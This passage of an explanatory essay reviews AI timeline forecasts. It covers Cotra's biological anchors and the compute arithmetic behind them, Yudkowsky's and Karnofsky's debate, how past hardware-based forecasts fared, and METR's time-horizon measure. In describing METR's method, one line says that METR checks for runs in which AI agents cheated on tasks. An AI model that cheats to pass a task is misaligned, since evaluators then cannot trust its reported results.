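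The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra didn't think a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, so she centred this estimate about a thousand times higher.

The genome anchor is based on a system whose number of parameters matches the information in human DNA. Evolution searched through genomes that could grow into brains, which hold much less information than the brains themselves, rather than through all possible brains. Human researchers might manage something similar.

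The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and did 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The table shows the weight Cotra gave each anchor. The compute estimates are round figures from a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra's own medians for the lowest and highest network anchors are one or two orders of magnitude higher.

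| Anchor | Rough training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴, before Cotra's adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of them is enough | Higher | 10% |

Alexander's later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), mentions five anchors, but Cotra's report has six.

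Cotra set a floor on training computation based on what companies had already tried. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, at a cost of around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, or at least made a lot of money from something close to it. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's.

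At the other end, Cotra thought 10⁴¹ FLOP was likely to be enough. She estimated that training AlphaStar took less computation than all the animals in our evolutionary history performed in one second, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first animals with neurons. Evolution was also wasteful, because populations were far larger than the search required and animals often succeeded by luck. She could see a case for raising the 10 percent in the last row to 25 percent, but not to 50.

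The evolution anchor is a less secure upper bound than its size suggests, because it counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environments. For her 10 percent figure, Cotra assumes that developers would have suitable training environments.

### From a training cost to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra projected three trends to predict when such a run would become affordable.

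- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.
- Algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, until it came to about 1 percent of a country's GDP.

Each anchor then gives a range of dates, and Cotra combined these ranges using the weights in the table. The result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 percent chance by 2100. The last figure is partly due to her cautious assumption that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century if none of the anchors was enough.

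These are dates for when somebody could afford the computation. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, guessed that building the system and having it change the economy could take up to four more years. According to passages that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra expected the model to give too high a probability for dates as early as 2025, because developers might have the chips before they had the data or had finished testing. She expected it to give too low a probability for dates as late as 2075, because by then somebody might well have found another way to build transformative AI.

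### How much an error matters

An enormous error in the required computation can make a fairly small difference to the date. Effective compute is the physical computation available multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, it gains log₁₀(*g*) orders of magnitude a year. An error of *n* orders of magnitude in the requirement therefore moves the date by

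*n* / log₁₀(*g*) years.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected growth of 3.6 times a year, but later data show 10.7 times. A tenfold increase takes about 1.8 years at the first rate and about one year at the second.

Errors in the brain estimate have a larger effect in the network anchors. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith estimated, the network has to be ten times as large, and each second of training takes ten times as much computation. The larger network also needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many examples, so total training computation rises about 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude.

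| Source of uncertainty | Orders of magnitude in training cost | Years at 3.6 times | Years at 10.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold error in the brain figure | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Brain at 10¹³ or at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 7.2 | 13 | 7 |
| Short or long horizon | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Lifetime or evolution, before adjustment | 17 | 31 | 17 |

Moving from one end of Carlsmith's range (10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s) to the other thus shifts the forecast by 7 to 13 years. That is a large uncertainty when predicting the year of arrival, but tolerable when asking whether transformative AI could arrive this century.

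The formula assumes steady growth, but Cotra didn't expect growth to stay at 3.6. If spending doubles every two years and the other two trends each double effective compute every 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year. Once spending reaches its limit and can rise only with GDP, at perhaps 3 percent a year, growth falls to about 1.8 times. A tenfold increase then takes almost four years, so an error in the compute requirement shifts later dates more.

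An error in the growth rate can matter even more than an error in the compute requirement. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10²³ FLOP. Reaching an effective 10³³ FLOP from there takes 18 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and less than 10 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7. The requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 40,000 to move the date that far at the slower rate.

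Alexander changed several assumptions in *Biological Anchors* at once. He altered the weights, cut maximum spending from 1 to 0.1 percent of GDP, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of the changes offset each other. He later noted that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result either. He also quotes Hobbhahn, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single, fixed values instead of ranges that change over time for important quantities, such as how quickly hardware prices fall and algorithms improve.

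### Yudkowsky's attack

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a dialogue in which he argues with a series of forecasters, and he wrote all the parts. Moravec did predict in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate for the brain. But Yudkowsky invented the lines in which Moravec defends the prediction, and those of the character who represents Open Philanthropy, so they show what Yudkowsky thought his opponents might say.

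His main argument is that the arrival of AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the second, and they know almost nothing about the third. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls, and AI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets it. We can be fairly confident that this will happen without having any idea when.

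Cotra assumed that the computation required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that new ideas don't reduce the requirement at a steady rate. If they did, he argued, somebody using only techniques from before 2017 could have matched the language model GPT-2 with about twice as much computation, and somebody using techniques from 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo. He thought neither was possible. In 2006 researchers didn't know how to train networks with many layers, and making networks wider didn't help much, so they had no good way to use the extra computation.

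*Biological Anchors* collects several answers to this. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. He thought computing power explained more of the progress, partly because researchers with more of it can run more experiments and find better methods. Mark Xu suggested that each method has a range within which more computation helps, and that a new method often helps mainly by extending that range.

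Christiano compared old and new chess programs. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more than 1,000-fold. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software looks much more important, because almost no amount of computing power would be enough to get a 1995 program to that level.

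Yudkowsky is therefore right that a steady rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading. The rate measures how quickly the compute needed for a result falls once somebody knows how to get it, not how long the first success will take. Cotra's forecast depends on an existing method, or something close to it, working at a large enough scale. Better ideas can only bring the date forward if one does, but otherwise we can't use estimates of the brain's computation to predict how long it will take to find a method that works.

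Yudkowsky's second argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky argues that a future AI will differ just as much from the brain in how it uses computation, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know so little about how either one uses it.

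The Open Philanthropy character then asks whether Cotra's calculation at least gives a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky says it would only if the system she describes would work, which he doubts. He suspected that a network with GPT's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4. But he also thought Cotra's dates were too late, and the character objects that he can hardly say both that the estimate isn't an upper bound and that it is predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and restates his view as two separate claims: biological estimates reveal very little about when AI will arrive, and, for other reasons, he expects it sooner than Cotra did.

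For people who insist on using biology, he suggests treating the computing requirement as moving between two anchors. Somebody who knew nothing about minds might have to repeat evolution, which he puts at about 10⁴³ operations, while somebody who knew a great deal might need little more than the computation of a single brain. He estimates that the discovery of modern training methods had already lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, and that further discoveries should lower it again. He considers both anchors bad, but they at least show that more knowledge reduces the computation needed.

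### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She had discussed the possibility that transformative AI would come from a completely different kind of AI. She argued that by the time developers can afford one expensive route, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. This argument holds even if nobody takes the expensive route, as long as that route would work.

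This is a good defence of the soft ceiling, but Cotra also used her result as the centre of a distribution. Karnofsky quotes her as saying that her probabilities should in principle be too low, because her model covers only one of many paths. She still treated them as a "rough central estimate", since other obstacles could cause delays, and admitted that she was combining many considerations informally. Yudkowsky's criticism is stronger against this use, because the model doesn't show that unknown shortcuts would speed up progress about as much as unknown obstacles would slow it down.

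Karnofsky preferred to use the model to set bounds on AI timelines. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by brute-force training on very long tasks, and that computing power probably wasn't the only obstacle. He guessed that narrow systems would prove useful first, attracting money and data, and that AI would gradually become broader until some combination of systems could automate enough of science. This view is close to premise 3, and he thought it was compatible with using biological anchors.

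His bounds consist of a probability for each date and the range within which he could sympathise with somebody who disagreed.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The model mainly informs the lower ends of these ranges. It projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford to train networks ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once, and that by 2100 they will be able to afford as much computation as evolution used. Karnofsky thought that anyone who gave transformative AI a very low probability of arriving by those dates should explain what else would delay it. The upper ends come mostly from his general caution about confident predictions.

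Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed most directly about whether methods like the existing ones would work at sufficient scale. Karnofsky thought that a design "not too far off" from GPT's was a strong contender, especially with decades for further innovation. A more accurate estimate of the brain's computing power wouldn't have settled this question about machine learning. General models have since far surpassed GPT-4, which counts in Karnofsky's favour, although developers have also changed how they train and use them.

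Yudkowsky had also made fun of the date. He cited a half-joking rule, which he attributes to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050. Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating both the rule and the match. Matthew Barnett checked the rule by fitting a line to past forecasts. The full set didn't follow it closely, but once he removed predictions later than 2100, the median forecast was 25 years away. If a forecast fits the rule, that is a reason to check its reasoning, but the fit doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

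Other readers doubted that computing power was the right bottleneck to model. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that language models happened to have an enormous amount of existing text to learn from, and that nobody knew what data or training environments more advanced AI would need. Another answered that companies can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to produce training material. That would work best for tasks people can demonstrate or grade quickly. If an example takes a year to complete, as the long-horizon anchor supposes, hiring more people doesn't shorten that time.

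### Is computation a better guide than watts?

Karnofsky answered the 20-watt comparison by listing conditions under which he would take power seriously as an anchor. Among other things, AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power for useful work. Machines would have to show roughly insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect, and start to succeed at tasks like vision as their power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. No better measure could be available. He thought computation met conditions like these and power didn't, since extra power helps mainly by allowing more computation.

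Alexander's *Biological Anchors* tests the comparison another way, with an imagined Victorian scientist who wants to predict the first spaceship and notices that the moon travels through space. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and the scientist takes the moon to be about 350,000 metres across. If ships double in length every 18 years, they will be as big as the moon in 2052, so the scientist predicts a spaceship then. The arithmetic is right, but making a ship longer does nothing to get it into space. Kokotajlo's comparison of engines with bird muscle is more useful because an engine with more power for its weight does make it easier to fly. A comparison of this kind is useful if increasing the measured quantity brings the goal closer, however different the machine is from the animal.

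By this test, the 20-watt comparison is a good objection to anyone whose whole argument is that a machine will match the brain once it uses as much of some resource. Equal power doesn't mean equal ability. A desktop computer of 1998 and a V100 chip both draw up to a few hundred watts, but the V100 does about 200,000 times as many operations a second. Nor does equal computation guarantee equal ability. By one measure, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at chess with about 1/44,000 of Deep Blue's computing power. A forecaster who has only a figure for the brain's resource use therefore has no good reason to treat it as a trigger or a median.

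The comparison with electrical power fails if the forecaster also has evidence that more computation makes machines more capable. Researchers have measured how neural networks improve as developers use more computation to train them, and the trend has held over many orders of magnitude. No similar trend exists for electrical power when the amount of computation is fixed. A forecaster with this evidence can use the brain figure as a rough guide to how much computation a machine might need, and the trend as a reason to think that more computation will help.

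The benchmark is only a rough guide because engineers don't fall short of evolution by any fixed amount. Alexander reproduces a table in which Christiano compared engineered devices with their natural counterparts, and the estimates span five orders of magnitude. An error that large in the brain figure would change the training compute in Cotra's neural network anchors by nine orders of magnitude. If available compute grows 3.6 times a year, that would move the forecast date by about 16 years. A median of 2052 would then mean very little, though a rough upper bound late in the century could still hold.

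One commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought the problem was deeper, because evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that the computation one search needs may be no evidence of how much the other needs. Karnofsky replied that even if two processes are very different, it can be reasonable to guess that the second will need no more computation than the first. If people are at least as good at using computation as evolution was, the amount evolution used is an upper limit on what they will need. To make a central estimate, a forecaster would also have to know how much better people are.

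In a December 2025 discussion called *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky summarised his old reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were false, and that if he had to name a direction, her timelines were too long. He thought it better to say "I don't know" than to publish a detailed answer based on bad premises. One defender of the method agreed that it was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense", but thought every other way of predicting timelines was worse.

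A funder choosing between research that might produce results in five years and research that might take thirty has to assume some range of dates. "I don't know" is a fair answer to someone who wants a specific year, but it is less helpful to the funder. Karnofsky's median was about 2060, but in the comments on his reply to Yudkowsky he said he often acted as though only 10 to 15 years remained, partly because he thought he could do the most good if AI came that soon.

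## How forecasts based on the benchmark have fared

Several of the dates that forecasters gave for brain-equivalent hardware have passed. Each forecast predicted both when computers would reach a given speed at a given price and what AI would be able to do by then. Either prediction could be right even if the other was wrong.

### Moravec's two forecasts

According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec's 1988 book estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations a second and predicted a supercomputer that fast by about 2010. Yudkowsky says it appeared in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already doing more than 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2002, and by 2008 the fastest supercomputer did 10¹⁵. The strong AI that Moravec expected around 2010 didn't come. Home computers could play chess at Kasparov's level by then, but AlexNet's success at recognising objects was still two years away, and nobody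 had a system with broad abilities.

A higher estimate of the brain's computing power would have given a more accurate forecast. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. But anyone can choose an estimate afterwards to fit the date. The match also looks like a coincidence, because DeepSeek-V3, a model with broad abilities, runs on far less than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

In his 1998 essay, Moravec took 10¹⁴ operations a second as equivalent to the brain and forecast separately when such hardware would arrive and when it would be used for AI. He wrote that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain and that their successors a decade later would be "more than powerful enough". He was right about the hardware, as IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005. But he thought nobody would waste a machine worth tens of millions of dollars on work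 any person could do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

By 2009 he was more cautious. Grace quotes him as saying that reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which would mean 2029 to 2039. His original date turned out to be more accurate. In January 2025 NVIDIA launched the RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $999. It does more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which is precise enough for most neural networks, and about half as many at 32-bit precision.

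By Moravec's estimates, a $1,000 machine has enough speed to match the brain but far too little memory. He put the memory requirement at 100 million megabytes, and the RTX 5080 has about 16,000, roughly a six-thousandth of that.

Moravec was also wrong about who would buy the hardware for AI. He pictured an expensive computer replacing one person, which would be a waste. But a general model can serve millions of people, so AI companies now build some of the largest computers in the world to train and run such models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, or about 2 million brains at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

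### Kurzweil and AI Impacts

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate of the speed needed to match the brain's function, by about 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2020. He was nearly right about supercomputers, since Japan's K computer passed that speed in 2011, but wrong about personal computers. In 2025, a $1,000 graphics card still had only about a hundredth of that speed.

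Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, looks much better than his date for cheap hardware. General models can already do many kinds of skilled work, and because companies run them in data centres, they didn't depend on powerful personal computers. Correcting only his hardware prices would have moved his AI date later, which is the wrong direction.

AI Impacts made a more careful forecast in 2017. It calculated the time until human-level hardware as

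years = log(*H* / *C*) / log(*R*),

where *H* is the computing power per dollar at which hardware would compete with a person, *C* is the computing power per dollar available in 2017, and *R* is the factor by which that improves each year. It put the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, based on how fast information moves within it. The project's ranges for *H*, *C* and *R* gave anything from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. It also considered a much broader set of brain estimates, and settled on a 30 percent chance that the hardware already existed, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25 percent chance that it would come later.

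We can check this forecast against AI Impacts' break-even price of $2.6 million for hardware that replaces one person. In 2017 NVIDIA's $150,000 machine did about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the low brain estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have cost $1.5 million, already below the break-even price. In 2025 an H100 cost roughly $30,000, so the higher estimate of 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would have cost about $10 million, four times the break-even price. Whether the forecast was right therefore depends on which brain estimate is correct as well as on hardware prices.

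The table compares these predictions with events.

| Forecast | Brain figure (operations per second) | Hardware predicted | Hardware arrived | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Supercomputer by about 2010 | By 2002 | Champion-level chess, but no broad system |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer by about 2008 | 2005 | Better chess and speech recognition, but no broad system |
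| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | By 2025, without the memory | General models that can do some hour-long software tasks |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Supercomputer by about 2010 | 2011 | IBM's Watson wins a television quiz |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Personal computer by about 2020 | Not by 2025 | Not applicable |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 30% by 2017, 75% by 2040 | Low figure by 2017, high figure not by 2025 | In 2017, strong narrow systems for images, translation and Go |

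The predictions about supercomputers were accurate or too cautious, but supercomputers matched these estimates of the brain's computing power more than a decade before anyone had a capable general model. This is strong evidence against expecting advanced AI as soon as brain-equivalent hardware exists, at least for estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second and hardware at supercomputer prices.

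### The price of a brain's worth of computation

In 2015 Grace calculated that renting enough hardware to match one brain would cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour, depending on the estimate of the brain's computing power. She assumed that 10¹³ FLOP/s cost about $1 an hour and that prices would keep falling tenfold every four years.

In 2025 cloud companies typically charged about $2 to $4 an hour for an H100, which does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at low precision. The table uses $3 for the later price. It also includes Carlsmith's figure, which he published five years after Grace's calculation.

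| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Hourly cost in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour on Grace's trend | Hourly cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted to FLOP/s by Grace | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | About 2009 | $0.09 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | $100 | 2015 | $3 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 | $30 |
| Emulation, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 | $3,000 |
| Emulation, electrophysiology | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 | $30 million |
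| Emulation, metabolome | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 | $30 billion |

The price of computing fell about 33-fold in ten years, or tenfold every six to seven years, whereas Grace's trend implied about a 300-fold fall over the decade. Some of the fall came from using less precise arithmetic, so the price of equally precise operations fell even more slowly. AI still improved faster than most forecasters expected, partly because companies spent far more on computing and found better algorithms.

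If Carlsmith's figure is right, brain-equivalent hardware became as cheap as a $100-an-hour worker in 2015. That October, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player for the first time, but no AI system had broad abilities. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. By Grace's reasoning, a wait this long after the hardware became affordable rules out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

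Published estimates of the brain's computing power span so many orders of magnitude that at least one was likely to give a date near the arrival of general models. Even if a gap of five to eight years is small for a method first used in the 1980s, we can count the match as a success for the method only if we have a reason to prefer that estimate that doesn't depend on knowing when the models arrived.

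### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 model did better than the simple hardware forecasts by predicting that AI would improve mainly because developers would train larger networks with more computation, which is largely what happened. But her median date for transformative AI, 2052, now looks much too late to most forecasters. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a more elaborate model that took its training requirement mostly from Cotra's anchors and added a feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020, and many of his criticisms also apply to Cotra.

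According to Alexander's account of Crox's report card, both forecasters were close on how quickly spending would grow and the price of computing would fall, but they didn't account for companies also training their models for longer. Their largest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year. The rate in Epoch AI's data was about 200 percent, or a factor of 3. Physical computation grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

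Alexander says the forecasters expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, the same number he gives for the measured growth of physical computation. The expected figure may be a slip, since Cotra's longer-term trends imply a factor of about 2.5. If 3.6 is right, the forecasters' error about algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the expected and actual growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

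Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 to measure how much computation each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise the training of a system nobody has built, and because such a system might need progress on several separate problems.

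Even without this adjustment, her estimate would have been too low. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 68 percent a year, far below 200 percent. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude depending on the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, but the most advanced models still had much more room for improvement.

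When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of about 2030. Alexander points out that Cotra's original model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving that early.

### Was the brain figure right, or did it hardly matter?

Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two inputs brings the forecast close to what many people now expect. He thinks Cotra's anchors also fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have left to go. But he says this may have been "just good luck" and that it is "still hard to tell".

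The date of 2030 is itself a forecast, so its agreement with other forecasts doesn't show that the anchors were right. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold each year since GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, the largest training runs of late 2026 should use about

10²³ × 10.7⁶ = 1.5 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP.

That is below Cotra's short-horizon anchor of about 10³⁰ FLOP and far below her medium-horizon anchor of 10³³. Developers have passed only the lifetime anchor, which they exceed even with Cotra's thousandfold adjustment, yet the world economy is growing nowhere near 30 percent a year. She gave that anchor only 5 percent of the weight, so its failure isn't surprising. Events haven't yet tested the anchors that most influenced her forecast.

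At the faster growth rate, the choice of anchor also matters less. Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, developers would reach 10³¹ in about 2028, 10³³ in 2030 and 10³⁵ in 2032. Overestimating or underestimating the requirement by a factor of 100 would therefore shift the forecast by only about two years. This assumes that growth continues at the same rate, which will be difficult once companies can't keep multiplying their spending.

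David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose point Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*, found a deeper problem with how Cotra converted a figure for the brain into one for a machine. She compared engineered devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Few of these comparisons have anything to do with how good AI algorithms were in 2020. The same method would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later, yet Cotra treated the result as the requirement in 2020 and reduced it each year after that.

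The starting year matters because algorithmic progress accumulates. Twenty years of progress cuts the requirement by about 2.3 orders of magnitude at 30 percent a year and by about 9.5 at 200 percent a year. If we don't know which year's algorithms the comparison with natural devices describes, correcting the rate of progress makes the requirement more uncertain. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

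The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's Bio Anchors model depended heavily on hardware continuing to improve, and added almost in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress was weak. The second criticism proved more important. Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and Alexander thinks no such change had happened by early 2026. But Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late. He had reasoned that AI could arrive early if existing methods worked sooner than she expected or if somebody found better ones, and existing methods did improve quickly.

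### Measuring tasks instead of brains

Forecasters in 2026 can observe general models doing useful work, evidence that Moravec and Cotra lacked. The most influential measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

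METR estimates it as follows.

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, using tools such as a programming environment. METR scores the results automatically and checks for runs in which the agent cheated.
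3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds where it crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks.

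METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task the finished system can do. It differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which helps determine how much compute training takes.

Kwa, a lead author on METR's original paper, describes a model's time horizon as the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes people two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The labour has to be one connected piece of work, so solving a thousand separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

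METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that summer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By early March, this already seemed much too conservative to her.

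METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the data available in early 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate. The analysis attributes the increase partly to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from whether they succeed, and predicts slower growth once companies can no longer easily expand that training.

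### How reliable are time horizons?

The newest models can complete nearly all of METR's original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had reduced its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

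Errors in the human times also affect the estimates. METR usually averaged only successful attempts and treated the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with uncertainty in those times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

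Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a simple relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models may have moved through the shorter range quickly without improving much.

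The biggest limitation is the choice of tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, vague goals and knowledge of what happened before. A new employee, who lacks that knowledge, is a better comparison for a model than an experienced one. METR found similar growth in other areas, but expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. So a one-day horizon in programming doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work in any office job, let alone in manual work such as plumbing.

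METR tried to address some of these problems in an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, and still found exponential improvement in some abilities. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the weak judgment models showed on *TasteVal*.

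### From a time horizon to a date

A forecaster who uses time horizons still has to decide how long a horizon would be enough. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself. If that means 100 to 500 working hours, the 12-hour horizon that Opus 4.6 had in February 2026 would need to double between 3.1 and 5.4 times. Models would reach that range between the end of 2026 and September 2027 if each doubling takes three and a half months, or between late 2027 and spring 2029 if each takes seven.

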